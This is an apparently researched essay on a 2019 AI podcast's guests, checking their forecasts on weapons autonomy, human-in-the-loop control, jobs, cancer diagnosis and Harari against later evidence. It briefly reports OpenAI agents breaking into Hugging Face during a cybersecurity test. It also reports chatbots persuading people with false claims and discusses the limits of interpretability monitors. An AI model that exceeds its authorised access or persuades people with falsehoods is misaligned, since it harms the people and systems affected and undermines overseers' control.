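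Khan got the chance to try her own approach. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that enforce antitrust law, from June 2021 to January 2025. The results in court have been mixed:

| Company | Who sued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | Justice Department, 2020 | A judge found an illegal monopoly in 2024. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. |
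| Meta | FTC, 2020; Khan's FTC filed a new version in 2021 | Meta won in November 2025, when a judge found that it no longer had a monopoly because of rivals such as TikTok. The FTC appealed. |
| Amazon | Khan's FTC, 2023 | The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027. |

Khan did not bring the Google case, the only one in the table in which a judge found a monopoly. Still, the judge's remedy supports her view that a free product can be part of an illegal monopoly. It also gives Lee some support, because the judge treated search data as a source of Google's power.

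### Weapons that choose their targets

Governments have an interest in AI beyond regulating it. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2019), a notice for the podcast's weapons episode from CNAS, the think tank where Paul Scharre works, traces both the internet and early AI to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI's applications are also dual use, since software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car can be adapted to recognise soldiers.

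Scharre, who served as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan before he worked on weapons policy, told the hosts a story about a goatherd there. Herding goats was good cover for a Taliban lookout, so soldiers had to judge from small signs whether a goatherd was one. *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, describes a girl of about five or six who walked a slow loop around his team with her goats while scouting for the Taliban. The laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, so the soldiers could lawfully have shot her. None of them suggested it, but a machine built to follow the law exactly might have fired.

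Once launched, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human permission. Israel has sold one, the Harpy drone, since the 1990s. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radar. The drone circles for hours, and when it detects the right kind of radar signal, it dives into the source and explodes. The crew has chosen the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the attack on that particular radar or checks whether it is next to a hospital.

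Scharre wanted designers to build limits into the weapons. They could, for example, confine a weapon to a certain area, period or type of target, and make it stop and wait for a person whenever it is outside those limits. He conceded that this makes the weapon slower, and it may lose to one that doesn't wait.

His book compares the problem to the stock market. In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices down by almost a tenth within minutes. Exchanges responded by introducing automatic halts when prices fall too fast. This works because an exchange can stop every trader at once, so pausing puts nobody at a disadvantage. No similar authority could halt the weapons of two opposing armies, so each army would have to trust that the other's weapons had similar limits.

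### The human in the loop

Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, thought the usual answer to such worries, keeping a human in the loop, was a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. A person must approve the machine's decision before it takes effect, but decisions in a modern battle come too fast for careful thought. That person also already depends on machines, because sensors gather the information and software selects what appears on the screen. Someone who approves a target on that basis may add very little judgement of their own, like the witness who picked Trevis Williams out of a line-up that face recognition had filled.

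An accident in the Iraq war shows both problems. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They trusted the system and fired, killing the jet's two airmen. A human was in the loop, but the crew had almost no time to catch the system's error.

Danzig said, "I'm rather confident we will lose control." In his 2018 report *Technology Roulette*, he used "loss of control" to cover accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions between complex systems, and he argued that the race for military superiority makes these more likely.

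The podcast took its name from a comparison with 1914, which is about this kind of loss. Europe's armies had planned their mobilisations around railway timetables, and each feared that a rival would be ready first. On 1 August the German emperor, hoping that France might stay out of the war, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the plan had taken a year to prepare. The head of the army's railway section later insisted that he could have done it.

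If he was right, the timetable mattered less than the generals' belief in it. In that case, the comparison supports Danzig better than it would if the timetable really had been impossible to change. People made every decision in 1914, and they had days rather than seconds, but they still deferred to a system that seemed too complicated to change. The comparison is weaker as a prediction, since armies have relied on automated defences for decades without accidentally starting a general war.

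### What recent wars show

The first prominent report of an autonomous weapon attacking people came from Libya. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces there had targeted retreating soldiers with Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone on its own.

The war in Ukraine has made it clearer why armies want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have added software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. A person usually still picks the target. But jamming gives each side a reason to hand over more of the task to software, whatever its generals think about human control. Scharre's limits would be hard to keep under that pressure.

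The strongest support for Danzig's view comes from Gaza, although the system used there was not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied that it used a machine to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike but did little to check the program's choice of target.

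None of these cases amounts to the wider disaster that Danzig's forecast suggests. People can also lose control of AI that isn't a weapon. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Countries have been slow to agree on international rules. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but those talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a General Assembly resolution urging progress towards an agreement, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but none exists. The main exception is a narrow one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

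American policy does not require a human in the loop for other weapons. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement just once, when launching a weapon like the Harpy.

In February 2026 Clark's company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Khan's distinction applies here too, because citizens had voted for neither Anthropic nor its limits, though many people will approve of those limits.

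Scharre was still worried about speed in December 2025, when he discussed a possible "battlefield singularity" in an interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*. The term comes from Chinese military writing and means the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. An army that reached it would have to give up control over individual decisions or accept being slower than its enemy. Scharre's view is close to Danzig's, though Scharre continued to look for limits that rival armies might accept.

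### Explainable AI

Arati Prabhakar was more optimistic. She ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017, when it set up a research programme on explainable AI, and later became President Biden's science adviser. Explainable AI is meant to give people reasons for a program's outputs that they can check. If a program labels a lorry as a missile launcher, for example, an explanation might highlight the parts of the image that most affected the result. If those parts show the road and not the lorry, engineers know the program has learned the wrong thing.

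This could make weapons safer before anyone uses them, because testers have time to study the explanations. It does less to address Danzig's concern, because an operator with 20 seconds to act has little time to study them.

The explanations also have to be true, and researchers still can't guarantee that for the most capable models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult. His team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. He was writing about language models, not weapons. In a weapon, a plausible but false explanation could do more harm than no explanation, because it would give a hurried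 operator another reason to approve the shot.

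## What did guests expect AI to do to work, medicine and human abilities?

Kai-Fu Lee made the season's boldest forecast about work, which the hosts summarised in iHeartRadio's *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2019) as automation replacing 40% of the world's jobs within fifteen years.

Lee had been more careful that January in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*. When the interviewer asked whether 40% of jobs really would be displaced, he answered, "I would say displaceable." He also acknowledged that it might take 25 years. A job is displaceable once a machine could do it, but it disappears only if an employer decides to use the machine. Lee's forecast is therefore hard to test, because employment figures can't refute it.

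He was less careful later, when he told Fortune (2024) that another of his forecasts, that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027, was "uncannily accurate". If he meant jobs that people have lost, he was far off. American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026.

Ian Bremmer worried less about job losses than about what technology might do to people themselves, and he gave the podcast no numbers or dates for those losses. In 2021 he said on his own programme that AI would soon displace many low-skilled workers (GZERO Media, 2021).

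### Layoffs and employment

The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the November total at 75,321, up 71% from October. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 of those cuts and for 142,393 from January to November, about a fifth of all cuts announced in that period.

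These figures come from companies' own statements. A chief executive may prefer to attribute a cut to AI when weak sales made it necessary, and some plans stretch years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for instance, intends to use automation to shrink its supply-chain workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), total announced cuts were also 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts they attribute to AI are a very small share.

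Payroll records are better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied eleven exposed occupations in Denmark and found almost no effect on pay or hours. The two results are compatible, because employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of their current staff. Both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026.

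Forecasts for the next decade still vary widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, but he has since softened that view.

Lee thought the safest jobs were those built on human contact, such as nursing, childcare and psychiatry, because AI could not do them and customers would refuse a machine even if it could. The first reason looks weaker now. In a study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), health professionals compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum and rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic. The second reason has held up better. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human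 ones did, but the effect shrank when people learned that a machine had written them.

### What robots could do

Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, agreed with Lee about human contact and gave a historical argument for it. People once earned a living mainly with their muscles. Engines took over most of that work, so employers began paying for minds instead. If AI takes over mental work too, Pratt reasoned, society will need something else to value, and it could decide to pay much more for teaching and care. The hosts objected that the market doesn't currently reward such work. Lee proposed redistributing money from the very rich, though he admitted he didn't know how.

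Pratt wanted robots to support people rather than replace them. His institute was building Guardian, a driving system that leaves a person at the wheel and steps in to prevent a crash. It was also building a machine to help old people pick things up from the floor. He said it was easy to build a helper that takes over a task and leaves its owner feeling old. He also said other companies were trying to remove the driver because there was more money in it. Alphabet's Waymo has since removed the driver from its taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities.

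George Kantor of Carnegie Mellon had a robot that drove through a breeder's fields and measured the growth of a thousand varieties of sorghum, a staple grain in parts of Africa and India. The breeder still chose the best varieties. Kantor also hoped that machines would spread orchard work more evenly over the year. A typical orchard employs about a dozen people all year and a hundred more at harvest, and he thought twenty permanent, better-paid workers would be an improvement. The hosts pointed out that about ninety of the people who now work the harvest would have to look for work elsewhere.

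The hosts were too optimistic about robots that pick fruit. They said a British machine could pick 25,000 raspberries a day, compared with 15,000 for a person. The *Guardian* reported that May that 25,000 was a target for the finished machine, while the prototype took about a minute to pick one berry. The hosts also said vacuum harvesters would soon pick apples in Washington State. Abundant Robotics, the best-known maker of such machines, closed in 2021.

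Factory robots have come further, but much of the evidence comes from their makers. Figure, an American company, reports that its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots repeated one task in a building designed for machines. In 2019, Lee expected automation to reach drivers, chefs and waiters, but he more recently told an audience at Peking University that physical work still offers plenty of openings because robots lag behind AI models.

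### Films, recipes and music

Lee had once thought creative jobs were safe too. WBUR (2018) quotes him listing scientists, storytellers and artists among the people AI could not replace.

The guests in *Chocolate Chicken Chicken Cake* were already using machines for this kind of work, with very uneven results. Ross Goodwin had trained a network on science-fiction screenplays, and it wrote the script of *Sunspring* (2016), a short film whose lines are mostly grammatical but barely connect. Goodwin thought of such programs as instruments, and argued in his essay *Adventures in Narrated Reality* (2016) that they don't replace writers, just as pianos don't replace pianists.

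Janelle Shane collected AI mistakes, such as the ice-cream flavours Peanut Butter Slime and Strawberry Cream Disease, which one of her networks invented. In a 2019 TED talk, she argued that the danger is AI doing exactly what people ask, which may not be what they want, rather than rebelling. *Sleepwalkers* never devoted an episode to this worry about badly specified goals.

Drew Silverstein's company, Amper, sold software that composed background music. He distinguished functional music, which a customer needs for an advertisement or a video, from music people value because of who made it, and he aimed to make only the first kind. Cristóbal Valenzuela's Runway ML let artists use machine-learning models without writing code.

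Machines have since become far better at all of this. Runway now makes its own video-generating models and signed an agreement with the film studio Lionsgate in 2024. Porter and Machery (2024) asked ordinary readers to tell ChatGPT's poems from famous poets' work. The readers did slightly worse than chance and rated ChatGPT's poems higher. Experts might have done better, but most customers aren't experts. Silverstein's distinction has held up better than Lee's list, because some people still care who made something even when they can't tell by looking.

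### Diagnosing cancer

Kaleidoscope still carries a description of the episode *Algorithm, M.D.* that calls AI "already better than human doctors" at diagnosing skin and breast cancer. The research by the episode's guests does not support such a broad claim.

Sebastian Thrun and his colleagues published *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* in 2017. They took a network that had learned to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin. Then they tested it against 21 dermatologists on images of growths that biopsies had already identified. The dermatologists decided from each image whether to investigate further or reassure the patient. The network did better than the average dermatologist, though a few dermatologists matched or beat it.

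In a clinic, a dermatologist can also feel the growth, ask whether it has changed and compare it with the patient's other moles. Members of the team later reported that the network was more likely to call a growth cancerous if the picture included a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the growths that worry them. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested three networks, including one trained on the same data, on a more varied set of patients. All three did much worse than in their original tests, especially on dark skin.

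Regina Barzilay's model estimates future cancer risk rather than diagnosing cancer. Yala, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) tested how well it predicted cancer within five years. They compared it not with doctors but with Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard formula based on factors such as age and family history. Their best model placed 31% of the women who later developed cancer in its highest-risk tenth, compared with 18% for the formula. This was a real advance, but more than two-thirds of the future cancers were still outside the top tenth.

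There was better evidence on diagnosis by the time of the broadcast. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared a commercial program with 101 radiologists on more than 2,600 mammogram examinations. The program did about as well as the average radiologist and worse than the best. So in 2019 it was fair to say that AI had matched typical specialists at judging images in a test.

Randomised trials have since tested AI in actual screening. The largest to report, MASAI, divided about 106,000 Swedish women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported what screening found, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the cancers diagnosed in the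 two years before the next screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue | 68 | 45 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 76 more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. The fall in cancers between screenings could easily be chance, but the researchers set out only to show that AI support was no worse, and they succeeded. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports using AI alongside radiologists but does not show whether AI would do better alone.

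A smaller Swedish trial tested something closer to Barzilay's idea. Salim and colleagues (2024) used AI to identify women whose mammograms looked clear but whose risk seemed high, and offered a random half of them an MRI scan. The scans found cancer in 36 of the 559 women scanned, about one in sixteen.

### What doctors and patients might lose

The 76 extra cancers found in MASAI are relevant to Siddhartha Mukherjee's warning about overdiagnosis. If all of them had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer cancers between screenings, but it had only 11 fewer. Many were therefore probably slow-growing. Some would have become dangerous later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others may have been harmless. The trial can't yet distinguish the two, so Thrun's demand for more data and Mukherjee's caution are both still reasonable.

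Mukherjee also worried about what doctors would lose. In *A.I. Versus M.D.*, a 2017 *New Yorker* article for which he interviewed Thrun, he distinguished knowing that a spot is a melanoma from knowing why melanomas arise. Doctors often come to ask why through long practice at diagnosis. He feared that if they handed that practice to machines, medicine might get better at what it already does but worse at working out what it should do instead. According to WNYC, he has since co-founded Manas AI, a company that combines AI and medicine, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

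Some evidence suggests that doctors lose skills after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish specialists who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The specialists found at least one growth in 28% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result fits the concern that the physician Robert Wachter raised at Stanford Medicine about keeping people alert when a machine is usually right.

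AI has not made radiologists redundant, and American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Lee had told the podcast that AI would do doctors' analytical work and leave them to provide the warmth. By that reasoning, radiologists should have been the first to lose their jobs, because they analyse images and seldom meet patients.

### Brain-controlled machines

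Andy Schwartz's work restores abilities people have lost. Collinger, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) reported that within thirteen weeks Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down, could move a robotic arm in three directions, turn its wrist three ways and close its hand.

She had to guide it by sight because she could not feel what it touched. Flesher and colleagues (2021), also at Pittsburgh, sent signals from sensors in the robotic hand into a paralysed man's brain, which cut the typical time he needed to pick up and move an object from about 21 seconds to 10. Card and colleagues (2024) decoded the words that a man with motor neurone disease was trying to say, with 97.5% accuracy, and he used the system to talk with his family. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had put implants in more than twenty people by early 2026, mainly to let them control computers.

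The hosts had linked Neuralink to Bremmer's main fear. He expected technology to give some people better memories, faster pattern recognition and less need for sleep. He thought the rich would get these first and, judging from history, that those left behind would "get treated like animals or worse". Nothing in the work of Schwartz or his successors comes close to such enhancements. Moving an object in ten seconds is a great gain for a paralysed man, but a healthy person can do it in one or two.

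### Harari and Thrun on freedom and ability

The hosts saved Yuval Noah Harari for the final episode, but they had introduced his phrase "useless class" three weeks earlier, right after Lee's remark about an "underprivileged majority". Thrun also appears in the finale. He had explained and defended machine learning in two earlier episodes.

Harari had set out his argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). Democracies and markets both treat people's feelings as the final authority on how to vote and what to buy. But he argued that feelings come from biochemical processes in the brain, so anyone with enough biological knowledge, data and computing power could learn to predict and manipulate them. People would then let algorithms choose their careers and partners, much as they already let their phones choose a route, and would lose their freedom without anyone forcing them. Those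 whose work had no economic value would also lose the power to resist.

In a 2017 conversation at TED, Thrun argued that much office work is repetitive, that AI can learn such work by watching experts, and that people freed from it will have time to create. He said AI would also let beginners work with the skill of experts. He thought people had invented hardly any of the things worth inventing.

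Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found some support for Thrun's view among more than 5,000 customer-service workers. An AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. But such gains can disappear when people stop using the AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let Turkish pupils practise mathematics with ChatGPT. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but when they sat an exam without it, they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of that harm.

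Harari's argument depends on machines gaining influence by knowing each person intimately. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with chatbots. The chatbots changed minds, but having personal information about the user made them only slightly more persuasive. They were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, many of which were false.

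Harari has moved away from the idea that machines will rule people by reading them. In the IMF's *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024), he was more concerned about machines writing the stories that people's trust in one another depends on. In *Nexus* (2024) and again at Davos in January 2026, he described AI as an agent that makes its own decisions and no longer as a tool. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July fit that description better than the algorithms in his 2018 book, which served their owners.
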